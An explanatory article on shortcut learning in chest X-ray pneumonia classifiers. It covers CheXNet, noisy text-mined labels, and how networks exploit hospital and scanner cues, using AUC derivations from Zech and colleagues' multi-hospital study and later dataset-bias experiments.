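# Shortcut learning in pneumonia-detection models: how a classifier comes to rely on features that are not signs of the disease

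## How a pneumonia classifier is trained and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model relies on features that predict the right answer in its training data but are not what its designers wanted it to detect. Pneumonia classifiers are a well-documented example. These programs take a chest X-ray and return a probability that the patient has the disease. Anything in the image that helps with the prediction is a cue. A white patch in the lung is a cue, and so is the lettering that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, if pneumonia is more common among that hospital's patients than at the other hospitals. A classifier that relies on the lettering can score very well on new X-rays from the same hospitals and then do badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

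### Pneumonia and the chest film

Pneumonia is an infection of the lower respiratory tract. Bacteria, viruses and fungi can cause it, and patients tend to have fever, chills, cough and shortness of breath, according to ContagionLive's *2025 American Thoracic Society Clinical Practice Guideline Updates* (2025). Fluid and inflammatory cells fill the air spaces in part of the lung. They absorb more X-rays than air, so that part looks white on the film, while healthy lung looks dark. Radiologists call a solid white region a consolidation and use looser terms, such as "opacity" and "infiltrate", for less definite whitening. The visible changes that the disease itself produces are called radiographic findings.

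These findings are not specific to pneumonia. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes the appearance of pneumonia as often vague, overlapping with other diagnoses and easy to confuse with benign abnormalities. *Accuracy of Lung Ultrasonography versus Chest Radiography* cites a study of 3,423 emergency patients in which chest films picked up only 43.5% of the opacities seen on CT, and only 26.9% of the opacities reported from film were there on CT. A smaller emergency study, *Diagnostic performance of chest X-ray for the diagnosis of community acquired pneumonia*, compared film readings with a review of each case by three physicians using fixed diagnostic criteria. Radiologists reading the film caught 69.0% of the pneumonias and correctly ruled it out in 77.8% of the other patients. The radiologist and the treating physician agreed 71.4% of the time.

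Doctors therefore start from the history and physical examination and use the chest X-ray to confirm the diagnosis. CT is more accurate, but it costs more and delivers about 6.1 millisieverts of radiation, against 0.1 for an X-ray, as *Concordance of chest x-ray with chest CT by body mass index* explains, so the X-ray usually comes first. A pneumonia diagnosis is a judgement about the patient, but a classifier has to make it from the image alone.

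### From hospital archive to trained network

Training requires many labelled films, and having radiologists label each one by hand would be very expensive. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) instead extracted labels from reports that radiologists had already written at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two text-mining programs searched each report for disease names, and hand-written grammatical rules discarded mentions that the radiologist had negated ("clear of focal airspace disease") or hedged ("which may represent pleural reaction"). The remaining disease names became the image's labels. The enlarged version of the dataset, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 frontal films and 14 possible labels. Only 1,353 films, or 1.2%, carry the pneumonia label.

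Most work on pneumonia classifiers traces back to CheXNet, which Rajpurkar and colleagues built at Stanford later in 2017. They counted every film with the pneumonia label as positive and every other film as negative, including films labelled only "consolidation" or "infiltration". The model is a convolutional neural network with 121 layers. It slides small filters across the image, and each layer combines patterns from earlier layers, until the last one returns a single number between 0 and 1. The Stanford group started from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, shrank the films to 224 by 224 pixels, and randomly flipped some of them left to right to add variety.

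Training then adjusts the network's millions of parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For a film with label *y* (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) and predicted probability *p*, CheXNet used the weighted cross-entropy:

L = −w₊ · y · log *p* − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − *p*)

Before weighting, the loss on a positive film is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, if the network returns 0.9, and about 2.3 if it returns 0.1, so a confident error produces a large loss. The weights compensate for the rarity of the disease. The weight w₊ is the fraction of negative films in the training set, and w₋ is the fraction of positive ones. At a prevalence of 1.2%, an error on a positive film adds about 82 times as much to the loss as an equally bad error on a negative film, which stops the network from learning to predict "no pneumonia" for everybody. After each batch of 16 films, an optimiser adjusts the parameters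 in the direction that lowers the loss.

The formula contains the label, the prediction and two constants. Nothing in it refers to lungs. Two networks that return the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one gets them from consolidation and the other from lettering in the corner. (Which of the two training tends to produce depends largely on which cue is easier to learn.)

A classifier must be tested on films that were not used to train it. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly assigned 28,744 patients to training, 1,672 to choosing between versions of the model, and 389, with 420 films, to the final test. Splitting by patient was important because splitting by film would have put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Oakden-Rayner (2019) found in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* that patients with more than one film account for 84% of the dataset, and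 many of these are probably intensive-care patients whose daily films barely change.

The usual score on such a test is the AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the network scores two films with pneumonia at 0.9 and 0.4, and three films without it at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The film at 0.9 outranks all three negatives and the film at 0.4 outranks two of them, so five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving all five scores would change the probabilities they represent but not the AUC, which depends only on their order.

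Even when a random split keeps all of a patient's films on one side, the test films come from the same hospital, scanners and report-mining software as the training films. Testing on them is called an internal test. An external test uses films from hospitals that supplied no training data, and its results can be very different. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four public datasets and tested them on all four. One network trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUC of 0.921 on held-out NIH films, averaged over six labels including pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.723 on films from a Spanish hospital, 0.652 on films from Boston and 0.516 on films from Stanford, which is close to guessing. The drop shows that a high internal score does not guarantee a high score at other hospitals. It does not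 prove that the network had learned a shortcut, because different patients and labelling rules account for some unknown part of it.

### What Stanford claimed, and the trouble with the labels

Rajpurkar and colleagues claimed that CheXNet detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They compared it with four Stanford radiologists who had independently labelled the 420 test films. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). Because they had no outside standard of truth, they scored each reader, human or machine, against each of the other four sets of labels and averaged the results. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, with a 95% interval on the difference of 0.005 to 0.084. One radiologist scored 0.442, higher than CheXNet.

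The figures measure agreement with other readers, and agreement was poor all round. The Stanford group acknowledged that the radiologists also worked from a single frontal view without the patient's history. The university's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), presented a narrow lead at reading isolated films as a lead at diagnosis. A year later the same group ran a stronger comparison, with nine radiologists and a reference standard set by three chest specialists. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) reports an AUC for pneumonia of 0.851 for the successor model and 0.823 for the radiologists, which the group described as "No difference".

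The training labels are a bigger problem. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked at 50 films from each class of ChestX-ray14 and asked whether the labelled finding was visible. Counting anything that could plausibly be the finding, 60% of the pneumonia labels were correct, and this fell to 50% under a rule closer to clinical practice. Oakden-Rayner was the only reader and worked from films with reduced grey levels, and with 50 films the 60% could be off by about 14 points in either direction. Even so, it is far below the 88.9% that Wang and colleagues reported for their own pneumonia labels on 900 NIH reports.

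Both figures can be right, because Wang and colleagues checked the labels against the text of the reports and Oakden-Rayner checked them against the images. Radiologists do not list every finding in a report. If a report says only that nothing has changed since last time, even flawless text mining will mislabel the film. The text mining also made errors of its own, and its precision for pneumonia fell to 44.4% on reports from a public collection called OpenI.

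Pneumonia may also not make sense as a category for images. ChestX-ray14 treats pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration as separate classes, but Oakden-Rayner points out that a radiologist can rarely tell them apart without clinical information. CheXNet's positive and negative films could therefore look the same, and the difference may be something the reporting doctor knew, such as a fever. Oakden-Rayner accepts this but replies that a model can only learn from what is in the image. But images also contain information about things other than the lungs. If the ward or the scanner indicates something about how ill the patient is, a network can use it to guess what the doctor knew.

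Later datasets have better labelling software but the same basic difficulty. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, released 224,316 films from Stanford with a third label, "uncertain", alongside positive and negative. They included pneumonia "despite being a clinical diagnosis", and more studies were labelled uncertain for it (8.34%) than positive (2.44%). In their worked example, a radiologist describes a pattern that could be an atypical infection or chronic scarring, and the software labels pneumonia "uncertain". Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report that the CheXpert software wrongly labelled as pneumonia, although the report concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

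Testing usually does not expose bad labels, because the test set's labels come from the same software. A network that reproduces the software's errors is scored as correct, and Oakden-Rayner worries that such models fail silently. CheXNet's comparison with radiologists avoided this problem by using new human labels, but its headline AUC for pneumonia, 0.768 on held-out NIH films, was measured against the software's labels.

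### Shortcuts among decision rules

A trained network is a decision rule that maps images to answers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort such rules into four nested classes: all possible rules; those that fit the training data; those that also pass a test on similar data; and the intended rule, which keeps working when conditions change. Their toy example is a network that tells pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. For each class, the table gives a rule that belongs to it but to no narrower class, with an invented pneumonia parallel.

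| Class of rule | Stars and moons | Pneumonia parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | "Star" if there is a white pixel | "Pneumonia" if there are ribs |
| Fits the training data | Memorise the training pictures | Memorise the training films |
| Also passes a test on similar data | Go by the position of the object | Go by the hospital's lettering |
| Intended rule | Go by the shape | Go by the changes in the lung |

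Shortcuts are the rules in the third row, which pass the internal test but don't do what people wanted. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network on the toy pictures, it learned to classify them by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once they moved the objects. No test on pictures with the same layout could have revealed this, because position, shape and even the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all give the right answer there.

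Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure under harder conditions. In medicine, it helps to widen the definition slightly to include rules that work on data like the training data but, under other conditions, either fail or work for the wrong reason. Suppose two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients at the bedside and print the same word on those films. A rule based on that word, learned at one hospital, would still work at the other, but few doctors would call that detecting pneumonia. The wider definition requires someone to decide which reasons are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme also requires a judgment, since which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

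### Two routes from the disease to the image

A causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, makes the distinction less a matter of taste. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, draw one for the chest film and stress that it is only part of one plausible account. With the hospital added, it has three strands:

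- pneumonia → changes in the lung → image
- pneumonia → symptoms → department → scanner and projection → image
- hospital → look of the image, and hospital → share of patients with pneumonia

A patient who is too ill to stand is X-rayed at the bedside with a portable machine. The X-rays then normally pass from front to back (the AP projection) instead of from back to front (PA), which changes the apparent size of the organs, and the machine may print "PORTABLE" on the image. These features carry information about how ill the patient is, but that information doesn't come from the lungs. What they indicate also depends on local practice. Sicker patients usually have AP films, but in the Stanford data that Janizek and colleagues used, the pneumonia label was more common on PA films.

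The hospital can be a confounder, a variable related both to how the image looks and to how often the disease is present. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which dataset an X-ray came from, and it was almost never wrong. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that pneumonia rates also differed across three hospital systems. When rates differ in this way, a classifier can predict the label fairly well by recognising the hospital. This association is spurious, meaning that it comes from how the data were assembled and may not hold elsewhere.

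The arrows also clarify what it means to say that a classifier should use "causally relevant" features. Here, the term refers to features on the path that runs from the disease through the lungs to the image. Pneumonia causes a white patch on the image, and the classifier infers the disease from the patch. Pneumonia can also be the reason a patient has a bedside film, but that effect does not lie on the path through the lungs, so it is not a legitimate cue. Fluid in the air spaces absorbs X-rays in every hospital, whereas hospitals differ in how they decide to use a portable machine.

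## Pooling X-rays from hospitals with different pneumonia rates

Zech and colleagues trained the same network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems with very different pneumonia rates, first separately and then together. They tested each version on a third system that had supplied no training data. On new X-rays from the original two systems, the version trained on both had an AUC of 0.931, far above either single-site version, but almost all of that improvement came from distinguishing between the two hospitals.

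### Three hospital systems

The 158,323 frontal X-rays came from NIH (112,120, the ChestX-ray14 collection), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (42,396) and a patient-care network in Indiana (3,807). The share labeled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in the Indiana network.

Differences between the patients account for part of this gap. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, compared with 47 at NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai films were taken at the bedside of inpatients, while every Indiana film came from an outpatient. Other findings were also more common at Mount Sinai, where 46.1% of films had a label for fluid around the lungs, compared with 11.9% at NIH.

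Labelling accounts for another part of the difference. Mount Sinai's films came without labels, so Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a text classifier to label the rest. The classifier counted a film as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The NIH software discarded such hedged mentions, so the same sentence in a report could make a film positive at Mount Sinai and negative at NIH. In Indiana, human curators had read the reports. The rates of 34.2% and 1.2% therefore don't measure quite the same thing, and Zech and colleagues could not say how much of the difference came from the patients and how much from the labelling.

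Zech and colleagues reproduced CheXNet and trained it to detect nine findings at once because the extra labels helped training, but they studied only its pneumonia output. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and kept all the Indiana films for testing. The table gives the AUCs, with 95% intervals for Indiana. The bottom row is for a rule that scores each film only by its hospital. Its AUC is 0.5 at any single hospital because it gives every film there the same score.

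| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |
| Hospital only, no image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

Both single-site models did significantly worse at the other training hospital than at their own. The NIH model fell from 0.750 to 0.695 and the Mount Sinai model from 0.802 to 0.717. Their falls in Indiana were not significant, but the study's abstract goes too far in calling performance there "equivalent". Indiana had only 39 positive films and the confidence intervals were about 0.16 wide, so the test could easily have missed a fall of 0.05.

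None of these models would have been a good screening tool. Zech and colleagues set each threshold so that the model caught about 95% of the positive films in the test set. At that threshold, the pooled model found 38 of Indiana's 39 positive films, but it also flagged 77% of the negative ones, or roughly 2,900 false alarms.

### How much the hospital predicts by itself

Zech and colleagues added the hospital-only rule after outside reviewers had seen the first analysis. The rule ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film without using the images. On the mixed test set, its AUC was 0.861, almost the same as that of the model trained on Mount Sinai films (0.862).

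A short derivation shows why the figure is so high. Let *p* be the share of positive films that come from the high-rate hospital, and *q* the share of negative films that come from the low-rate hospital. A tied pair counts as half in the AUC, and a random pair of one positive and one negative film falls into one of three cases:

- With probability *pq*, the positive comes from the high-rate hospital and the negative from the low-rate one, so the rule gets the order right.
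- With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), it is the other way round and the rule gets the order wrong.
- Otherwise both films come from the same hospital and tie.

Adding the first case to half of the third gives:

AUC = *pq* + ½[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*] = (*p* + *q*)/2

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positive films, so *p* is 0.915. NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 negative films, so *q* is 0.799. The average of *p* and *q* is 0.857, slightly below 0.861 because these counts cover the whole archive, whereas Zech and colleagues scored the rule on the test films. Their published sensitivities, specificities and accuracies imply a pneumonia rate of about 36% among Mount Sinai's test films, compared with 34.2% among its films in the whole archive, which raises the average to about 0.86.

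The formula also shows that recognising a patient's group helps little when one group supplies most of the positives and most of the negatives. Mount Sinai's portable films came from inpatient wards (28,841 films, 41.1% with pneumonia) and the emergency department (2,235 films, 32.8% with pneumonia). The difference in rates is statistically significant, but the wards supplied most of both classes, so *p* is 0.94 and *q* is only 0.08. A network that recognised the department perfectly and used nothing else would have an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance.

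### Where the pooled model's 0.931 comes from

The pooled model's score can be broken down in the same way. In the whole archive, 73% of positive-negative pairs combine a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative. Another 18% are within Mount Sinai, 7% are within NIH, and the remaining 2% combine an NIH positive with a Mount Sinai negative.

Suppose the pooled model ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film. It would correctly order the 73% of pairs in which the film with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the film without it came from NIH. It would misorder the 2% in which the hospitals were reversed. Suppose also that it kept its actual scores within each hospital, 0.805 at Mount Sinai (18% of pairs) and 0.733 at NIH (7%). Its overall score would be 0.73 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733, or 0.929 using unrounded shares. The reported score was 0.931.

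The pooled model therefore behaved almost exactly like a single-site classifier combined with a hospital detector. A doctor would want help finding pneumonia among patients of the same hospital, and the pooled model was not noticeably better at this than the models trained at each hospital alone (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and 0.733 against 0.750 at NIH).

The hospital shortcut does not explain all of the cross-hospital sorting. The model trained only on Mount Sinai films could not have learned that NIH films are usually negative, yet its published AUCs imply that it ranked a Mount Sinai positive above an NIH negative about 90% of the time. For the model trained only on NIH films, the figure was about 80%. Sicker patients have whiter lungs, so a classifier that reads the lungs correctly will rank many of them higher. These models may also have learned that bedside films more often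 show pneumonia, which would have the same effect. The figure rises to nearly 100% when the network trains on films from both hospitals, and knowing the hospital helps produce that increase.

Zech and colleagues compare the pooled model's AUC of 0.931 on the mixed films with its 0.815 in Indiana, and count the difference as one of three significant failures to generalise, out of five comparisons. But recognising the hospital can raise the AUC on the mixed test set, not on films from a single hospital. If something that all Indiana films share raises all their scores equally, the AUC there does not change. A fairer comparison for 0.815 is the model's AUC within each training hospital, 0.805 and 0.733. By that standard, the pooled model did not get worse in Indiana. Its AUC there was also higher than that of either single-site model, though with 39 positive films the intervals overlap heavily.

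A hospital cue can make all of a model's predicted probabilities too high or too low. Zech and colleagues measured calibration slopes, which should be close to 1. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH films and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai films. A hospital that took either model's percentages at face value would badly misjudge how many of its patients had pneumonia.

### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

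NIH and Mount Sinai differ in more than their pneumonia rates, so the natural data cannot isolate the effect of the rates. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates in men and women. Only the split of positive cases between the hospitals varied.

In the two "severe" cohorts, 990 of the 1,000 positives come from one hospital, so *p* is 0.99. The other hospital supplies 9,990 of the 19,000 negatives, so *q* is 0.526 and the hospital-only AUC is 0.76. The same calculation gives 0.71 for the "mild" cohorts and 0.5 for the balanced one. The table lists these values beside the AUCs that Zech and colleagues reported for the trained networks.

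| Cohort | NIH rate | Mount Sinai rate | Hospital-only AUC | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| NIH mild | 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai mild | 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is the study's best evidence that the network relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. The internal score rose as the gap between the hospitals' pneumonia rates widened, whichever hospital had the higher rate. The two cohorts with more pneumonia at NIH also scored higher than the balanced one, whereas they should have scored lower if pneumonia were easier to see in Mount Sinai's X-rays. When the rates were equal, recognising the hospital could not help the network predict pneumonia, and the internal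 and Indiana scores were almost identical.

The networks score higher on the Mount Sinai cohorts than on the NIH cohorts, even though the hospital-only rule does equally well on both. The pairs of films from the same hospital can explain most of this gap. About 47% of the pairs in a severe cohort lie within the high-rate hospital, and networks ranked films more accurately at Mount Sinai (0.802) than at NIH (0.750). Perfect sorting by hospital, combined with those within-hospital scores, would give 0.90 for the Mount Sinai severe cohort, where the network had 0.899, and 0.88 for the NIH severe cohort, somewhat above the network's 0.849.

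The Indiana column suggests that imbalance also made the networks somewhat worse at detecting pneumonia, with the AUC falling from 0.732 in the balanced case to 0.683 and 0.641 in the severe ones. A network that can lower its loss by recognising the hospital may learn less about the lungs. The evidence is weaker than in the internal column, because all five networks were tested on the same set of only 39 positive films, and the interval for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps the one for Mount Sinai severe (0.552 to 0.730).

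Moving the positive cases also changes which pneumonias the network trains on, although Zech and colleagues describe the cohorts as differing only in prevalence. The balanced network learned from both hospitals' positives, while the Mount Sinai severe network learned almost entirely from Mount Sinai's, where pneumonia was labeled liberally. Some of the drop in performance on the Indiana X-rays could come from this narrower set of examples.

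### Pooling other datasets

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tried pooling on a larger scale, with four public datasets: ChestX-ray14, Stanford's CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain. They made 108 comparisons, one for each ordered pair of datasets and each of nine labels. In each comparison, they trained one network on the first dataset and another on both, then tested the two networks on X-rays from both hospitals.

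They measured worst-group accuracy by dividing the test films into four groups (films with and without the disease at each hospital) and recording the lowest accuracy among them. A network that becomes more accurate on one hospital's patients but less accurate on the other's can raise its pooled AUC, as Zech's did, but its worst-group accuracy will reflect the loss.

Adding the second hospital's films lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%, even though the added films came from the hospital on which the network was then tested. When Compton and colleagues held the amount of training data constant, the share rose to 51%. Pneumonia was among the worst affected labels, with few improvements and many large falls. Its rate ranged only from 1.3% to 6.8% across the four datasets, so pooling can do harm even when rates differ less than they do between NIH and Mount Sinai.

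The researchers checked whether the hospital was responsible by comparing changes in accuracy across groups of films. A rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone is right about positive films from the high-rate hospital and negative films from the low-rate one, and wrong about all the others. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose in the groups that this rule gets right and fell in the groups that it gets wrong. Better reading of the lungs should not lower accuracy in any group. However, this evidence is indirect, and accuracy also depends on the threshold for calling a film positive. Networks tend to classify films as negative when a disease is this rare, and the median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 0.16. Adding films that change the overall rate could shift this tendency, which could explain some of the losses.

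One remedy is to equalise the rates, as in Zech's balanced cohort. Compton and colleagues discarded negative films from the hospital with the lower rate until the two rates matched. In 45 of the 47 cases where ordinary pooling had done harm, balanced pooling did better, but it outperformed training on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. Of the 61 cases where ordinary pooling had not done harm, balancing made the result worse in 26, probably because it threw away useful films. Anyone combining two archives should try balancing, but also keep the single-hospital model as a comparison.

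### How a network recognises the hospital

All of this requires the network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test X-rays, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

To find which parts of an X-ray identified the hospital, the researchers took 100 NIH X-rays and divided each into a grid of 49 regions. They used the network's last convolutional layer to calculate how strongly each region alone indicated NIH. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions indicated NIH with a probability of at least 95%, and no X-ray had fewer than 21 such regions. The corners were especially informative. Technicians often place a metal letter there to mark the patient's left or right side, and these laterality markers differ between hospitals.

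The grid does not quite prove that the rest of the film was enough to identify the source. Each convolution mixes in neighbouring pixels, so a region in the last layer reflects a wider area than its own square and could pick up a nearby marker. Later experiments settled this by removing the markers. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, sampled 100,000 frontal films from each of the four datasets that Compton and colleagues used. They converted the films to one size and file format, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners with black squares. A standard network still identified the dataset with an F1 score of 99.3%. With everything blacked out except the lungs, the heart and the large structures between them, it scored 99.0%.

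Dack and Dai attribute this mainly to brightness and texture. When they shuffled all the pixels of the cropped films, which destroys every shape but preserves the mix of greys, the network still scored 62.5%, against about 25% for guessing. They may understate the role of anatomy, since a network given only the outlines of 14 body structures scored 88.6%. Patients and their positioning also seem to differ between the datasets.

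Even a tiny piece of a film can be enough to identify its source. Compton and colleagues cut out a square of eight by eight pixels from the centre, far from any marker. A network given only that square could tell films in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from films in ChestX-ray14 and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy, and could name the exact dataset with 73.0% accuracy. The difference between the two pairs may have little to do with hospitals. Dack and Dai had to convert the ChestX-ray14 and PadChest files from PNG to JPEG to match the other two, so image compression could help distinguish the pairs.

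Rafferty and Rajan used only PA films for the network they trained to identify which dataset an X-ray came from, so differences in projection don't explain the near-perfect results either.

Networks can also encode which hospital an X-ray came from without being trained to identify it. Compton and colleagues took networks trained to detect a disease and fitted a simple linear classifier to the outputs of the next-to-last layer. The classifier identified the hospital almost perfectly, even when the network's training data included none of the hospitals being identified. The same outputs gave only 70 to 80% accuracy in detecting the disease.

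Recent models still encode information about where a film was taken. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) examined 18 public foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then reused for many tasks. Using 20,000 films from 79 American sites, they tested whether a linear classifier could identify a film's origin from the numbers these models produce. The classifier picked the right scanner manufacturer out of 15 for 85.7% of the films, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common manufacturer. It picked the right institution out of 37 for 46.6% of the films, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common institution.

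That second result is well below the 99% that networks reach on the big public datasets. Distinguishing four archives is easier than distinguishing 37 institutions, and institutions in the same health system may share equipment. Part of the dataset signature also probably comes from how each archive processed its files before release.

A network can encode which hospital an X-ray came from without using that information to predict pneumonia, so recognition tests show only that the cue is available. The evidence that networks use it comes from the engineered cohorts and from the pattern of errors that Compton and colleagues found.

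### Two scanner makers inside one hospital

Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove such cues. Zech and colleagues trained another network to distinguish portable films from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those from its emergency department, and it correctly classified all 5,805 inpatient and all 449 emergency test films.

They worked out the reason only afterwards, by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm films with inverted greyscale, so that air looked white instead of black, and these films also had distinctive lettering for the side of the body and for portable use. The inversion is obvious in any single chest film, but the team had trained its networks without noticing it because the archive, with 42,396 films, was too large to look through one at a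 time.

The cue was barely predictive here, since the hospital-only formula gives an AUC of 0.51 for the two departments. It could be much more predictive at a hospital that used one make of scanner in intensive care and another in its outpatient clinic.

### Did the network read a metal token?

A simpler account of the study has become a standard example of shortcut learning. In Geirhos and colleagues' version, the classifier identified hospitals almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the film, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The part about pneumonia rates is well supported, but the claims that the classifier used the token and that it learned little about pneumonia are not.

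The published heatmaps that highlight the token came from the network trained to identify the hospital. That network had no pneumonia labels, so its heatmaps cannot show what the pneumonia classifier relied on. Zech and colleagues had also adjusted the heatmaps to highlight only the most influential regions; before the adjustment, most of each X-ray indicated the correct hospital. They state that their networks did not need the token, and the later experiments with covered corners support this.

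The AUCs indicate that the classifier learned more than a little about pneumonia. A model trained at one hospital cannot use the hospital to separate positives from negatives, because all its training films come from the same place. The single-site models still scored between 0.695 and 0.756 at hospitals they had not been trained on. The pooled model scored 0.733 and 0.805 within its training hospitals, where identifying the hospital does not help either, and 0.815 in Indiana. These scores are mediocre for a diagnostic test, but a model that had learned only to recognise hospitals would have scored 0.5 on each.

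Some of this accuracy may still have come from features outside the lungs. In an essay about the project, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech used heatmaps to look at individual films. Unlike the earlier heatmaps, these came from a network trained on NIH films to predict disease. They show how the probability of pneumonia suggested by each region of the film compares with the average rate in the dataset.

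One patient had suspicious changes in the lower right lung. The network gave the X-ray a 5% probability of pneumonia, placing it in the top 2.5% of a dataset where the average was 1.2%. In the map of how each region affected the prediction, two of the most worrying parts of that lung counted against pneumonia. The strongest evidence for pneumonia came from the lower edges of the image, which show nothing medically relevant. Zech suggests that the framing may have revealed which scanner was used or how the technician took the X-ray.

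The network gave a second film a 2.4% probability of pneumonia, higher than 88% of the dataset. The visible abnormality in the upper right lung strongly lowered this probability. The edges of the film raised it, and the laterality marker and the printed word "PORTABLE" raised it to a lesser degree. In both cases the network ranked a suspicious film fairly high but apparently misread the suspicious area.

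A metal marker therefore does appear in the evidence about pneumonia prediction, but its role differs from the one in the popular story. The network could have used the marker to identify which machine took the film, and so perhaps how ill the patient was. It could not have used the marker to identify the hospital, because all of these films came from NIH. A cue related to the machine could also work at other hospitals, so an external test might not expose it.

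The essay shows only a handful of films, chosen to illustrate the problem, and does not count how often the network behaved this way. Zech could not measure the effect of portable films because the NIH dataset does not record which films are portable. In some other examples, the network did detect the changes in the lung. Zech concludes, more mildly than popular accounts do, that the networks learned some features specific to a hospital and others "that work at outside hospitals".

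## Why training favours the easier cue

Two explanations of shortcut learning are often confused. The first is statistical. If a hospital's lettering on the X-ray carries information about the label that the lungs do not, even a perfect predictor will use it. The second concerns optimisation, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters. Even when the lungs alone are enough to determine every label, training may produce a network that relies on the lettering. A better training method can help only with the second problem, while preventing the first requires changing the data or the objective.

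### When the mark adds information

Take an archive in which half of the films show pneumonia. A sign in the lung agrees with the label on 80% of films, and a hospital mark agrees with it on 95%. Among films with the same label, the two cues err independently. An ideal predictor then adds up the evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of pneumonia divided by the probability of no pneumonia:

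log-odds = ± log(0.80/0.20) ± log(0.95/0.05) = ± 1.39 ± 2.94

Each term is positive if its cue points to pneumonia and negative if it points the other way.

| Lung sign | Hospital mark | Log-odds | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 4.33 | 98.7% |
| Absent | Present | 1.56 | 82.6% |
| Present | Absent | −1.56 | 17.4% |
| Absent | Absent | −4.33 | 1.3% |

When the mark and the lung sign disagree, the predictor always follows the mark. Its accuracy on new films from the same archive is therefore 95%, the same as it would be with the mark alone. The lung sign changes only the predictor's confidence, but this still lowers the average cross-entropy loss from 0.199 to 0.160.

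At a hospital where the mark appears on half of the films regardless of disease, the same predictor is right 50% of the time, whereas the lung sign alone would be right 80% of the time. At a hospital where every film carries the mark, the predictor calls every film positive, so it is right about half of the time if half of the patients have pneumonia. Its AUC, however, is 0.80, because a mark on every film does not affect the ranking.

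None of this depends on neural networks or a shortage of data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that much of the research on shortcuts studies cases like this, where the best predictor for the training data also uses the shortcut. Pneumonia classification is probably such a case. Oakden-Rayner could not confirm many of the pneumonia labels from the images, so the lungs do not fully determine the label, and the hospital can provide some of the missing information. The results from the cohorts with engineered pneumonia rates also fit this explanation, since the networks relied more on the hospital as it became more informative.

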